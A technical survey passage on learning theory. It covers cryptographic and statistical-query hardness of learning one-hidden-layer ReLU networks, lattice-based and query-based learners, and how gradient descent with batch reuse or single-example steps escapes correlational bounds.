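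## Evidence against all polynomial-time algorithms

The query bounds leave open whether algorithms that use individual examples could do better, as Gaussian elimination does for parities. Gaussian elimination treats each labeled example as an exact linear equation, so every label must be correct. For parities on 1,000 bits, it needs slightly more than 1,000 examples. If one label in ten is wrong, the probability that 1,000 labels are all correct is about 10^(−46).

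Structures other than exact linear equations also allow such a shortcut. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) considers two clusters of points centred at u and −u, for an unknown unit vector u. The clusters are completely flat in the direction of u. Methods based on low-degree polynomials need about d² points to find u, while lattice reduction needs only d + 1. Like Gaussian elimination, lattice reduction exploits exact algebraic structure and breaks down under noise of size 1/d^c. The result is consistent with the statistical query bounds for Gaussian mixtures because the clusters in those mixtures have some thickness in the hidden direction.

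### Recovering a hidden wave from exact labels

For neural networks, the corresponding example is the periodic neuron

f(x) = cos(2πγ w·x),

where w is an unknown vector of length 1 and γ is the frequency. This is the kind of wave that Shamir studied in 2016. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network can approximate it closely on any bounded range, with a width polynomial in γ.

When γ = 2√d, a nearly correct guess of w is almost useless. For d = 100, a wave whose direction is 3° off has a correlation below 10^(−8) with the true wave. For d = 1,000, there are 10^27 directions whose waves are practically orthogonal to one another, so a learner needs about 10^21 correlational queries at a tolerance of 0.001.

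Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, nevertheless learn the wave in polynomial time from d + 1 examples with almost exact labels. A label y_i reveals how far γ w·x_i is from the nearest whole number, and this distance is z_i = arccos(y_i)/(2π). Hence

γ w·x_i = k_i + s_i z_i,

where the whole number k_i and the sign s_i = ±1 are unknown. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy an equation λ_1x_1 + … + λ_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0, whose coefficients the learner can compute. Taking the inner product with γw gives

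Σ λ_i k_i + Σ (λ_i z_i) s_i = 0.

The learner knows every λ_i and λ_i z_i, so it only has to find the whole numbers k_i and s_i.

In one dimension, suppose that the unknown number γw is 3.3 and the inputs are 1 and √2. The products 3.3 and 4.6669 are 0.3 and 0.3331 away from the nearest whole numbers. Since √2·x_1 − x_2 = 0, the learner looks for a solution of

√2·k_1 + 0.3√2·s_1 − k_2 − 0.3331·s_2 = 0.

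The solution k_1 = 3, s_1 = 1, k_2 = 5, s_2 = −1 gives γw = 3 + 0.3.

Trying all combinations would take too long with many examples, so the learner treats the search as a lattice problem. A lattice consists of all sums of integer multiples of given vectors. For example, (8, 5) and (5, 3) generate a lattice that contains the much shorter vector (1, 0), because 5·(5, 3) − 3·(8, 5) = (1, 0). The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, finds fairly short vectors in a lattice. In a suitably constructed lattice, such a vector contains the numbers k_i and s_i. The learner then finds w, up to sign, by solving linear equations.

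The labels must be extremely precise, because otherwise many wrong combinations also come close to zero. Song and colleagues' guarantee holds for noise of up to about e^(−d³), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100, it requires labels that are correct to more than 400,000 decimal places.

### Continuous Learning with Errors

With more noise, the problem appears to be hard for every efficient algorithm. The evidence comes from a problem called Continuous Learning with Errors, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. Each example consists of a Gaussian input x and the number

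z = γ w·x + ξ mod 1,

where ξ is small Gaussian noise and "mod 1" means subtracting the nearest whole number. If γ = 20, w·x = 0.734 and ξ = 0.01, the sum is 14.69 and z = −0.31. An algorithm receives either examples of this form or pairs in which z is uniformly random and independent of x. It has to tell the two cases apart slightly better than by guessing.

Bruna and colleagues linked Continuous Learning with Errors to GapSVP, the problem of deciding whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice has length below t or at least α·t, for some factor α > 1. If γ is at least 2√d and the noise is only polynomially small, a polynomial-time algorithm for this task would yield a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that solves GapSVP with a polynomial factor α on every lattice. Cryptographers conjecture that no such quantum algorithm exists. The LLL algorithm guarantees only an exponential factor.

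Song and colleagues transferred this hardness to periodic neurons. Let φ be a function with period 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. Applying φ to z gives

φ(z) = φ(γ w·x + ξ) = φ(γ w·x) + ξ′, with |ξ′| ≤ |ξ|,

so each example becomes a slightly noisy example of a periodic neuron. If z was random, φ(z) is unrelated to x, and no hypothesis can beat the best constant. One can therefore run a learner on the converted examples and check its hypothesis on fresh ones. If it beats the constant by a clear margin, the original examples contained a hidden direction.

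But the new noise ξ′ depends on x in a complicated way, so this argument covers only learners that tolerate arbitrary small errors in the labels. Li and colleagues removed this limitation by adding fresh Gaussian noise to the labels, with standard deviation σ much larger than ξ. Shifting a wide bell curve by a tiny amount hardly changes it, so the total noise is almost indistinguishable from pure Gaussian noise. If a learner uses a million examples at σ = 0.01 and ξ has standard deviation 10^(−10), the conversion changes the learner's success probability by less than one percentage point. Continuous Learning with Errors is still hard with such small noise, as long as the noise shrinks only polynomially in d.

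### A triangle wave made of ReLU units

The remaining step is to replace the periodic neuron with a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. An ordinary approximation would add an error that also depends on x and might be too large for the added noise to hide. Li and colleagues avoid this error by choosing a triangle wave for φ. It rises and falls between −1/4 and 1/4 with slope ±1, so a ReLU network can reproduce it exactly on a bounded interval. On the interval from −1 to 1, six units are enough:

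ReLU(t + 1) − 2ReLU(t + ¾) + 2ReLU(t + ¼) − 2ReLU(t − ¼) + 2ReLU(t − ¾) − ReLU(t − 1).

The first unit starts the wave, the next four each reverse its slope, and the last one returns it to 0. Covering the interval from −R to R takes 4R + 2 units. The target is this network with t = γ w·x. Its hidden units all have weight vector γw and differ only in their output weights and biases (the constants inside them).

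Since γ w·x has standard deviation γ, it rarely leaves the interval if R is several times γ. For d = 100, γ = 20 and R = 200, the network has 802 units, and the probability that γ w·x falls outside the interval is about 10^(−23). A learner that is given polynomially many examples is therefore very unlikely to receive one where the network differs from an infinite wave.

### The theorem and its assumption

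The theorem of Li and colleagues applies to any width that grows faster than √(d log d) and to Gaussian label noise of any polynomially small size. If a polynomial-time algorithm could learn all one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of this width and beat the best constant predictor by at least 1/d^c, then a polynomial-time quantum algorithm would solve GapSVP with a polynomial factor. The learner may output any hypothesis that it can evaluate efficiently. Adding irrelevant inputs lowers the required width to any fixed positive power of d.

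The GapSVP conjecture concerns arbitrary lattices, but the quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 exploits the extra algebraic structure of a special kind of lattice. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, so the conjecture is unaffected.

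No such theorem could have been proved for the 2020 families, because an algorithm can detect them by squaring the labels, even with moderate noise. Squaring does not help with the triangle wave, because any function of φ(γ w·x) is also a periodic function of γ w·x. Brute-force search can still find w. Song and colleagues show that about d log d examples contain enough information to learn the cosine wave, even if the noise is a small constant.

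The query bounds remain useful because they need no unproven assumption. Song and colleagues point out that the two kinds of result are not directly comparable. The hidden-plane bound also covers much narrower networks than the theorem of Li and colleagues, which requires a width of at least some power of d.

### Smaller noise, exact labels and biases

Li and colleagues also consider much smaller noise, of size 2^(−d^η) for a constant η below 1/2. With η = 1/3, a polynomial-time learner would give a quantum algorithm for GapSVP in n dimensions, where n is about d^(2/3). Its approximation factor would be 2^(O(√n)), far smaller than the exponential factor of the LLL algorithm.

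The question is still open for exponentially small noise and exact labels. The triangle wave probably can't be used to prove hardness in these cases. Given an exact label y, γ w·x differs from either y or ½ − y by a whole number, so the learner has to find whole numbers and signs, as with the cosine. Lattice reduction should therefore work here too. A hardness proof for exact labels would need targets without such a simple algebraic structure.

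The known cryptographic hardness results for exact labels under Gaussian inputs apply to networks with at least two hidden layers and rely on Learning with Rounding or similar assumptions. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) bases hardness for two hidden layers on problems about general lattices and does not limit the number of examples in advance, but its inputs are uniform on a finite grid rather than Gaussian.

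The theorem also leaves open whether networks without biases are hard for all efficient algorithms. Without biases, a ReLU network that depends on a single direction has only one kink, at 0, so it cannot form a wave. A hard network would have to depend on several hidden directions, as the 2020 families do, but with structure that cannot be detected from the squared label. It would also need negative output weights, because the 2026 algorithm for positive weights runs in polynomial time and tolerates independent label noise.

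### Learners that choose their inputs

All these results assume the inputs are random. If the learner can choose them, the triangle-wave network is easy to learn. Near the origin it equals γ w·x, so for γ = 20 the input (0.01, 0, …, 0) produces the output 0.2w_1. One such input for each coordinate reveals w, and repeating the inputs averages out fresh label noise. About 1% of random Gaussian examples also fall on the central linear piece of the wave, but the learner cannot tell which ones.

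*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proves that a learner can learn every one-hidden-layer ReLU network, including networks with biases and mixed signs, if it can request the exact output at inputs it chooses. The running time is polynomial in d, the number of units, 1/ε and the bounds on the weights and biases. The squared error is still averaged over Gaussian inputs. Part of the motivation came from attacks that copy a deployed model by sending it carefully chosen inputs.

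The algorithm evaluates the network along a random line, where the output is piecewise linear with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. At each kink, the network's gradient changes by the unit's weight vector times its output weight. Measuring the gradient on both sides therefore reveals the unit, up to sign.

Finding the kinks is harder than it sounds. The network

ReLU(t − a) + ReLU(t − a − δ) − ReLU(2t − 2a − δ)

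is zero except for a small bump between a and a + δ. Binary search compares the slopes at the ends and in the middle of an interval, and if all three are zero, it cannot tell which half contains the bump. Chen and colleagues instead divide the line into many short intervals and compare the gradients at their midpoints. Kinks may still be too close together to separate, but the proof shows that this happens only when the units themselves are similar, and then a much smaller network can approximate the whole group. Linear regression combines the recovered units into a hypothesis.

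*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) also shows how to learn many networks with two hidden layers by querying them on chosen inputs, under mild assumptions that exclude special arrangements of the weights.

Searching for kinks works only for ReLU-like activations. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, gives a method for sums σ_1(v_1·x) + … + σ_n(v_n·x) in which each term may have a different activation. There may be more directions v_i than input dimensions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. The activations must have bounded slope, and no two directions can be nearly parallel. The answers to the learner's requests may contain small errors.

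Liu's algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different directions and frequencies. A term σ_i(v_i·x) contains only waves in the direction v_i, so the transform of the sum is concentrated on n lines through the origin. The algorithm repeatedly divides the space of waves into regions and keeps only those where the transform has substantial weight. This recovers, up to sign, every direction v_i whose activation σ_i is clearly nonlinear, and approximates the whole function on any bounded region, in polynomial time. The directions of linear terms can't be recovered because a sum of linear terms has no unique decomposition, as in the example of the two networks for x_1 + x_2.

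Liu drew inspiration from a similar search algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin designed for functions on bit strings. Their algorithm measures the weight of a region by averaging products f(x)f(x′) over pairs of inputs that agree on some of their coordinates. A learner that chooses its inputs can request such pairs, but random examples in high dimensions almost never contain them.

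## Which gradient-based training the bounds cover

The correlational lower bounds apply to gradient descent on the squared error when each gradient is known only to within some tolerance.

### From gradients to queries

Let h be the network in training, with parameters θ_1, …, θ_p. It may have any architecture and need not resemble the target. At each step, gradient descent changes every parameter in proportion to the derivative of the squared error. If ∂_j h(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to θ_j, then

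∂/∂θ_j E[(h(x) − y)²] = 2E[h(x) ∂_j h(x)] − 2E[y ∂_j h(x)].

The first average contains no labels, so a learner who knows the input distribution can compute it without data. The second is the answer to a correlational query with q = ∂_j h. As Goel and colleagues note, one step of gradient descent therefore takes p correlational queries, one for each parameter.

For ReLU networks, these queries have a simple form, which *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) uses to derive its own lower bound. If a hidden unit has weight vector v and output weight b, the derivative of the output with respect to v_j is b·x_j when v·x > 0, and 0 otherwise. So the gradient measures how the label correlates with x_j on one side of a hyperplane.

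The counting argument holds for every choice of queries, so the bounds apply whatever the network's depth, width and initial weights, as long as the initial weights do not depend on the target. They also apply to any step sizes, momentum or other rule that computes the next parameters from past gradients. Monitoring the training error does not help either, because the only part of it that is not correlational is E[y²], which is the same for every target in the family.

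For gradient descent, receiving the answer 0 to every query amounts to training on labels that are all 0.

### How many examples each step needs

Take the parity-sign networks with 10 relevant coordinates out of 1,000, scaled to norm 1. There are N ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 of them, each with 1,024 hidden units and so about a million hidden weights. Suppose the network in training also has a million parameters and takes a million steps. It then makes 10^12 queries. Since a successful learner needs more than (N − 1)τ² queries, the tolerance must satisfy

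τ² < 10^12/(2.6 × 10^23), or τ < 2 × 10^(−6), approximately.

An average this accurate takes about 1/τ² = 2.6 × 10^11 fresh examples. The whole run would need 2.6 × 10^17.

This calculation assumes that every derivative ∂_j h has norm at most 1. For the ReLU unit above, the derivative with respect to a hidden weight has norm |b|/√2, so the assumption holds when the output weight satisfies |b| ≤ √2. Larger derivatives do not change the number of examples, because they increase the correlation and the sampling error by the same factor.

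In general, the number of parameters times the number of steps times the number of examples per step must be at least about N. The bound would allow a network with ten times as many parameters to use a tenth of the examples per step over the same number of steps.

### Random errors instead of worst-case answers

Converting a tolerance into a number of examples is only a heuristic, because sampling errors are random, whereas the proof relies on worst-case answers. In *Learning sum of diverse features*, Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this but still use the conversion as a baseline for gradient descent.

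The difference matters when a learner repeats a query. Averaging Q answers reduces the error by a factor of √Q if the errors are random and independent, but an adversary can give the same wrong answer every time, in which case averaging does not help.

Oko and colleagues prove bounds for both worst-case and random errors when the target is a sum of M Hermite polynomials of degree n in nearly perpendicular directions. With worst-case errors, the required tolerance hardly depends on the number of queries Q, while with random errors it may be coarser by a factor of about √Q. They interpret both bounds as a minimum of about M·d^(n/2) examples. They also prove that, for n above 2 and M up to about √d, a one-hidden-layer network can learn such targets from about M·d^(n−1) examples, using a fresh one at each step. With d = 1,000, M = 10 and n = 4, the minimum is about 10^7 examples, which is consistent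 with the roughly 10^10 used in training but far below it.

Noisy gradient descent allows a proof without an adversary. Suppose the training method computes each correlation E[y ∂_j h] exactly and then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. A run on labels from a target f then differs from a run on all-zero labels only through the correlations of f with the derivatives ∂_j h.

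At any parameters the second run reaches, Bessel's inequality bounds the squared correlation of ∂_j h with a randomly chosen target by 1/N on average. Over p parameters and T steps, the squared differences therefore add up to at most pT/N on average. Standard inequalities for Gaussian noise then imply that the probability of any outcome differs between the two runs by at most

√(pT/N)/(2s),

again averaged over the targets. With pT = 10^12 and s = 2 × 10^(−5), this is 0.05.

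The second run uses no information about f, so its network beats the constant 0 by more than 0.01 on only a negligible fraction of the targets. The first run therefore beats it by that much on a randomly chosen target with probability at most about 5%. The noise level corresponds to the sampling error of 2.5 billion examples per step.

Zhao derives a bound for noisy gradient descent differently, by showing that a learner with correlational queries can simulate the whole run. An error of τ in each of p coordinates shifts the update by up to τ√p. If τ is about 2δs/(T√p), the noise hides this shift in all T steps, except with probability δ. This shows that polynomial-size training fails when N grows superpolynomially. But for a million parameters, a million steps, s = 1 and δ = 0.01, the tolerance is 2 × 10^(−11), at which the counting argument requires only about 100 queries. The run makes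 10^12 queries, so this derivation gives no useful bound in the example.

Real batches also have sampling error, which Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, include explicitly. For targets with values ±1 on bit strings, they prove that the trained classifier has an error rate of at least

1/2 − (J/s)·(1/b + C)^(1/4),

where b is the number of examples per step and C is the average squared correlation between two random targets. J adds up the lengths of the gradient steps that the same network would take on coin-flip labels. The term 1/b appears because even unrelated functions have a squared correlation of about 1/b on b random examples.

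This bound is useful only for very large batches. If J is 1,000 times s, it guarantees an error rate above 49% only with at least 10^20 examples per step. It guarantees nothing at b = 1, and Abbe and Sandon show that training on single examples can simulate any efficient learning algorithm.

The model of Feldman and colleagues, in which each query is answered on one fresh random example, also avoids worst-case answers. *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* proves bounds in this model for its polynomial targets when the labels contain Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, shifting the noiseless label by t changes the average over the noise of any query with values between 0 and 1 by at most 0.4t/σ, even if the query itself changes abruptly with the label. The bounds for queries that change slowly with the label therefore apply here too.

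### One fixed target

The counting argument shows that every learner fails on some target, but that target may depend on the learner, so the argument does not show that any particular target is hard. For example, a network whose initial weights already contained the pattern for coordinates 1 to 10 would have nothing left to learn about that target.

Ordinary initial weights do not favor particular coordinates in this way. If the first layer is fully connected and all its initial weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, renumbering the input coordinates does not change the distribution of the training runs. Training is therefore equally likely to succeed for S = {1, …, 10} and for any other set of ten coordinates, so if it fails on average over the family, it fails on every member.

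Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, turn this symmetry into a general theorem about noisy gradient descent. They limit the gradient of the network's output to length R, multiply each update by a step size η and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every parameter. After T steps, the probability of beating the constant 0 by at least ε is at most

ηR√(TC)/(2s) + C/ε.

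Here C is the largest average squared correlation that any function of norm 1 can have with the target's renumbered copies. For a parity-sign network of norm 1, these copies are the whole family, so C = 1/N. With η = 1 and R = √p, the first term is the same as in the calculation for random targets. So even one fixed parity-sign network is hard to learn with this kind of training.

If the initial first-layer weights are Gaussian, rotating the inputs also leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. Every hidden plane is then equally hard to learn, and the same argument applies to each member of the hidden-plane family.

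The argument fails when a target has few renumbered copies. The parity of all d bits has only one, because renumbering the coordinates doesn't change it. Abbe and Boix-Adserà left this case open for Gaussian initial weights. They found that a suitable network can learn to predict the full parity slightly better than chance if its initial weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1, so the initialization matters here.

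Shoshani and Shamir (2025) settled one version of the question in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They train a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with Gaussian initial weights and add Gaussian noise at every step. The inputs are uniform bit strings, the target is any fixed parity of k bits, and the loss is −E[y·h(x)], so lowering the loss raises the network's correlation with the label. A network with k + 1 hidden units can represent the parity exactly. But unless some quantity such as the number of steps is exponential in k, the trained network's correlation with the target is below e^(−k/18) in absolute value with very high probability.

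The proof depends on the correlation between a single unit and the parity. For a random weight vector w, the squared correlation between the parity and the indicator of w·x > 0 averages less than 6e^(−k/4). For special vectors, such as the one with equal weights on all relevant bits, the correlation can be as large as about 1/√k, so the gradient is not small everywhere. Shoshani and Shamir show that training behaves almost like a random walk and is very unlikely to reach the rare regions where the gradient is large.

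The theorem applies only to fairly large parities. With 10,000 input bits, 1,000 hidden units, a million steps and noise of standard deviation 0.01, the parity size k must be at least 1,608. At that size, the theorem guarantees a correlation below 10^(−38). In experiments, though, training already fails on much smaller parities.

The proof depends on the choice of loss because, with the squared error, the hidden units influence one another and their weights may no longer be spread evenly over all directions. Shoshani and Shamir handle the squared error only for a single ReLU, where the extra term just shrinks the weight vector. For even k ≥ 4, some single ReLU (possibly with output weight −1) has squared error at most 1 − 1/(8k²), but the error during training stays exponentially close to 1. The case of whole networks trained with the squared error remains open.

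This gap does not affect the 2020 networks. For a parity-sign network of polynomial size, k is at most of order log d, so the target has superpolynomially many renumbered copies whenever k grows with d.

### Other loss functions

For a general loss L(h(x), y), the gradient is an average of L′(h(x), y)·∂_j h(x), where L′ is the derivative with respect to the network's output. L′ must be linear in y for this average to be a correlational query plus a term that does not depend on y. Both the squared error and the logistic loss in the form used for boosting, log cosh h − y·h, satisfy this condition. The form log(1 + e^(−2yh)) is equivalent to the boosting form only for labels of ±1, and for real-valued labels its derivative is not linear in y.

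The absolute error |h − y| does not have this property, because its derivative is the sign of h − y. If the network outputs a positive constant c and the target is a parity-sign ReLU network, the average of sign(c − y)·(x_i² − 1) is nonzero exactly when coordinate i is relevant, because large labels are more common when the relevant coordinates are large. Gradients of the absolute error can therefore contain the kind of information that filtered PCA uses. This does not prove that training on the absolute error succeeds, but the correlational bounds do not rule it out.

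When the labels are random and take the values +1 and −1, the bounds cover every loss, because any function of such a label is linear in it. Goel and colleagues therefore also rule out the common practice of training a real-valued network with an efficiently computable loss and classifying by the sign of its output.

The loss used to evaluate the final hypothesis matters less. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) proves a correlational lower bound for several such losses, and only the constants in the error guarantee differ between them.

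### The experiments of 2020

Goel and colleagues also trained networks on their parity-sign family, with d = 14 inputs. The targets had 2^7 = 128 tanh units or 2^8 = 256 ReLU units. They trained networks five times as wide, with 640 tanh units or 1,280 ReLU units, by gradient descent on the squared error, using 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for each. The labels were either the target's exact outputs or random values of ±1 whose mean was the target's squashed output.

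In all four settings, the training error came close to zero while the test error stayed high. The plots show the median of 10 trials. Goel and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their lower bounds.

But the experiments cannot test the bounds, because the families are too small. There are only 3,432 ways to choose 7 coordinates out of 14, and 3,003 ways to choose 8. A correlation estimated from 6,000 examples has a typical error of about 0.013, and at this tolerance the theorem's lower bound is less than one query for either family. With exact labels, a learner could also find the target by computing the label's correlation with every candidate, since the target's correlation would clearly be the largest.

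A shortage of data could explain the high test error equally well. The networks had 10,241 and 20,481 parameters, more than enough to memorize 6,000 labels. The targets also have no low-degree component that would be easy to learn from a small sample, and a general polynomial of degree 7 in 14 variables has 116,280 coefficients, far more than the number of labels.

The training runs also used the same 6,000 examples at every step, so after the first step the network depended on the examples used to compute the next gradient. The conversion from tolerance to sample size assumes fresh examples at each step. Runs with fresh examples would show whether the network still fails when it cannot memorize its training set.

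## Training methods that the bounds do not cover

Gradient descent fits the correlational query model only if each gradient averages over so many examples that no single one matters, and the labels enter that average linearly. Training on very small batches violates the first condition. Training repeatedly on the same examples, or with certain losses such as the absolute error, lets the labels enter nonlinearly.

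### Training on single examples

A gradient step on one example can copy the whole example into the weights. Suppose a network computes h(x) = θ_1x_1 + … + θ_dx_d and all parameters start at 0. The squared error on (x, y) has derivative −2y·x_j with respect to θ_j, so one step of size ½ sets θ_j to y·x_j. If the label is +1 or −1, the weights then equal x or −x, and other parts of a larger network could use them in further computation.

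Abbe and Sandon prove that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can learn any problem on bit strings that some algorithm solves in polynomial time from random examples. It reaches almost the same accuracy as that algorithm when run on a polynomial-size network they construct, with special initial weights that do not depend on the target. The result still holds with small errors in the weights, of at most 1/(d²T) per step in a run of T steps.

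Such a network learns a random parity of d bits almost perfectly. By contrast, for large d, a polynomial-size network trained on exact average gradients with a little Gaussian noise needs at least 2^(d/10) steps to reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(−d/10).

Goel and colleagues point out that an unconditional proof that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn one-hidden-layer networks, whatever network it trains, would prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check can be solved in polynomial time. A learner could then quickly find a small network that fits all its examples, and with enough examples this network would also predict new ones well. Stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network could simulate this learner, so it would succeed too.

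The construction depends on changing many weights at once. Abbe and Sandon show that single-example training fails on parities if each weight has only about log d bits and each step updates far fewer than d/log d weights, because the network then cannot store a whole example. They also concede there may be no practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with a network that imitates it.

The universality theorem also does not provide a learner for the hard networks of 2020. It covers only bit strings with binary labels, and it only transfers existing algorithms. For exact real-valued labels, an efficient algorithm can use the squared label to find the relevant coordinates or the hidden plane. For the random ±1 versions, the bounds on general queries leave open only methods that use individual examples in ways other than through such queries, and the theorem does not supply one.

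### Batch size against precision

Larger batches do not necessarily prevent this kind of copying. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) studies gradients averaged over b fresh examples and then rounded to multiples of ρ. The inputs are again bit strings, the labels are 0 or 1, and every derivative is clipped between −1 and 1. For networks and training runs of polynomial size, whether the copying is possible depends on how b compares with ρ.

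| Batch size | What training can achieve on the best possible network |
|---|---|
| b < 1/(8ρ) | everything that any algorithm can learn from random examples |
| between 1/(8ρ) and about log d/ρ² | at least everything learnable from statistical queries; the exact power is unknown |
| well above log d/ρ² | only what statistical queries can learn |

The first threshold comes from counting. In a batch of b examples, the fraction with a certain property is a multiple of 1/b. If the error is below 1/(2b), rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact number of examples. (The factor 8 in the table allows for the way the network computes these counts.)

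A learner can extract an individual example from exact counts. It asks how many examples in the batch begin with a certain string of bits and, for each later position, how many of those have a 1 there. If exactly one example matches, the counts give all its remaining bits. If several match, the learner lengthens the string by one bit, chosen at random in proportion to the counts, and repeats the questions on a fresh batch. Extracting one example takes on the order of d rounds.

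When the batch size b is very large, the sampling error of about 1/√b is much smaller than the rounding error. The true average over all possible data would then be an equally valid answer, so the batch gives no more information than a statistical query would.

With 24 binary digits after the point, the universal range extends to batches of about two million examples. With 8 digits, it ends at batches of 31, and the range limited to statistical queries begins well above 65,000.

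Using the same m examples at every step gives a similar result. If the precision ρ is below 1/(8m), full-batch gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from m examples. The limits are less clear at coarser precision, because the proof that training cannot learn more than statistical query algorithms can requires mρ² to exceed roughly the number of parameters times the number of steps. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether full-batch training at a fixed precision could imitate every learner if the network and the number of steps grow polynomially.

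These networks are elaborate. For instance, part of the network implements a query about examples with label 0 by computing h(x) = 1 − wΦ(x), with w = 0 at the start. The network initially predicts 1 everywhere, so only examples with label 0 produce a gradient, and one step stores the average of Φ(x) over those examples in w. Other units track which query comes next. Abbe and colleagues say that this "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice".

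No single network can be universal, in the sense of being able to learn everything that is learnable. Every easily computed function is learnable, because a trivial learner can output it without looking at any data. A universal network would therefore have to learn all of these functions, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out.

### Two steps on the same examples

Reusing examples is much closer to ordinary practice. Consider a single hidden unit σ(w·x) with an output weight so small that the network's own output hardly affects the error. A gradient step on the squared error then adds a multiple of y·σ′(w·x)·x to w, where σ′ is the slope of the activation. Two steps on the same example give

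w_1 = w_0 + η y σ′(w_0·x) x and w_2 = w_1 + η y σ′(w_1·x) x,

where η is the effective step size. After the first step, the input to the unit is

w_1·x = w_0·x + η|x|² y σ′(w_0·x),

so it now depends on y. With t = w_0·x, a Taylor expansion of the second step gives

y σ′(w_1·x) = y σ′(t) + η|x|² **y²** σ′(t) σ″(t) + ½(η|x|²)² **y³** σ′(t)² σ‴(t) + …

The squared label thus appears in the second step, although the loss has not changed. Since |x|² is about d for Gaussian inputs, a step size of order 1/d is enough to make this term matter. If the second step used a fresh example x′ with label y′, |x|² would become x·x′, which is typically only about √d, and y² would become yy′.

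Suppose σ(t) = e^t, w_0 = 0 and η|x|² = 0.1. For y = 2, the second step adds 2e^0.2 ≈ 2.44 times ηx, and for y = −2 it adds −2e^(−0.2) ≈ −1.64 times ηx. If the two labels are equally likely, the first step averages to zero, but the second averages to about 0.4 times ηx. Correlational queries fail on the hard networks because of this kind of cancellation, and reusing the sample prevents it from being complete.

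The expansion does not apply to a ReLU unit, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, but the effect remains. The first step can switch the unit off for an example with a large negative label, and that example then contributes nothing to the unit's gradient in the second step.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, analyze whole batches whose size is proportional to d. Each example still changes its own input to the unit by a constant amount, and the other examples together add random noise of similar size. They call the effect hidden progress because the weights may not yet point towards the target at all after the first step.

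### Information and generative exponents

This benefit is best understood for targets y = g(u·x), which depend on a single unknown direction u. The difficulty of learning them depends on the information exponent p, the lowest positive degree in the Hermite expansion of g, and on the generative exponent s, the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the label.

For the target y = H_3(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6, the information exponent is 3. The label has zero correlation with z and with z² − 1. But

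E[y³z] = (945 − 945 + 405 − 81)/(6√6) ≈ 22,

so cubing the label reveals the direction at degree 1, and the generative exponent is 1. A threshold works too. For negative z, H_3(z) never exceeds 0.82, so a label above 0.82 can only occur when z is above 2. The average input among these examples, about 2% of the data, points along u.

H_4 has information exponent 4. Since H_4(−z) = H_4(z), no function of the label can distinguish u from −u, which rules out a correlation at degree 1. Squaring the label gives a correlation at degree 2, so the generative exponent is 2. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* states that a polynomial has generative exponent 2 if it is even and 1 otherwise.

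Transforming the label does not always help. For y = z²e^(−z²), almost every label that occurs comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Weighted by their probabilities, the two values of z² − 1 contribute −1/√y and +1/√y, up to a common factor. These contributions cancel for every y, so no function of the label correlates with z² − 1. Odd degrees also have zero correlation because the target is even, but degree 4 does not, so both exponents are 4.

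### How many examples training needs

A short calculation explains why fresh examples become expensive as p grows. A random initial weight vector w of length 1 has an inner product of about 1/√d with u. The part of the average gradient that points along u is proportional to the (p − 1)-th power of this, or d^(−(p−1)/2). The gradient from one example has length about √d, so averaging over n examples leaves noise of length √(d/n). To point towards u more clearly than a random vector does, the average needs

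d^(−(p−1)/2)/√(d/n) > 1/√d, and hence n > d^(p−1).

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* to explain why ordinary training on fresh batches falls short of the best possible rate. Smoothing the loss can reduce the number of examples needed to about d^(p/2), which matches the bound for correlational queries when tolerance is converted to a number of examples in the usual way.

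The table compares these rates with those for reused examples. All entries omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | p | s | Fresh examples, ordinary training | Minimum for correlational queries | Two steps per example | Minimum for general queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H_3(z) | 3 | 1 | d² | d^1.5 | d | d |
| H_4(z) | 4 | 2 | d³ | d² | d | d |
| H_10(z) | 10 | 2 | d^9 | d^5 | d | d |
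| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² | d³ | d² |

The rates for two steps per example come from *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, which proves that about d^(s−1) examples are enough when s is above 2, and about d otherwise. For polynomials, the proof shows that raising the label to some fixed power always lowers the information exponent to 1 or 2, and two steps on one example produce every power needed.

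The algorithm is recognizable as network training, with changes made for the proof. It trains the hidden layer first and the output weights afterwards. It takes two steps on each example, then moves the weights only part of the way to their updated values so that rescaling them to length 1 does not obscure the signal. For polynomial targets, the activations are polynomials with random coefficients, and the constant factor in the number of examples required grows exponentially with the target's degree.

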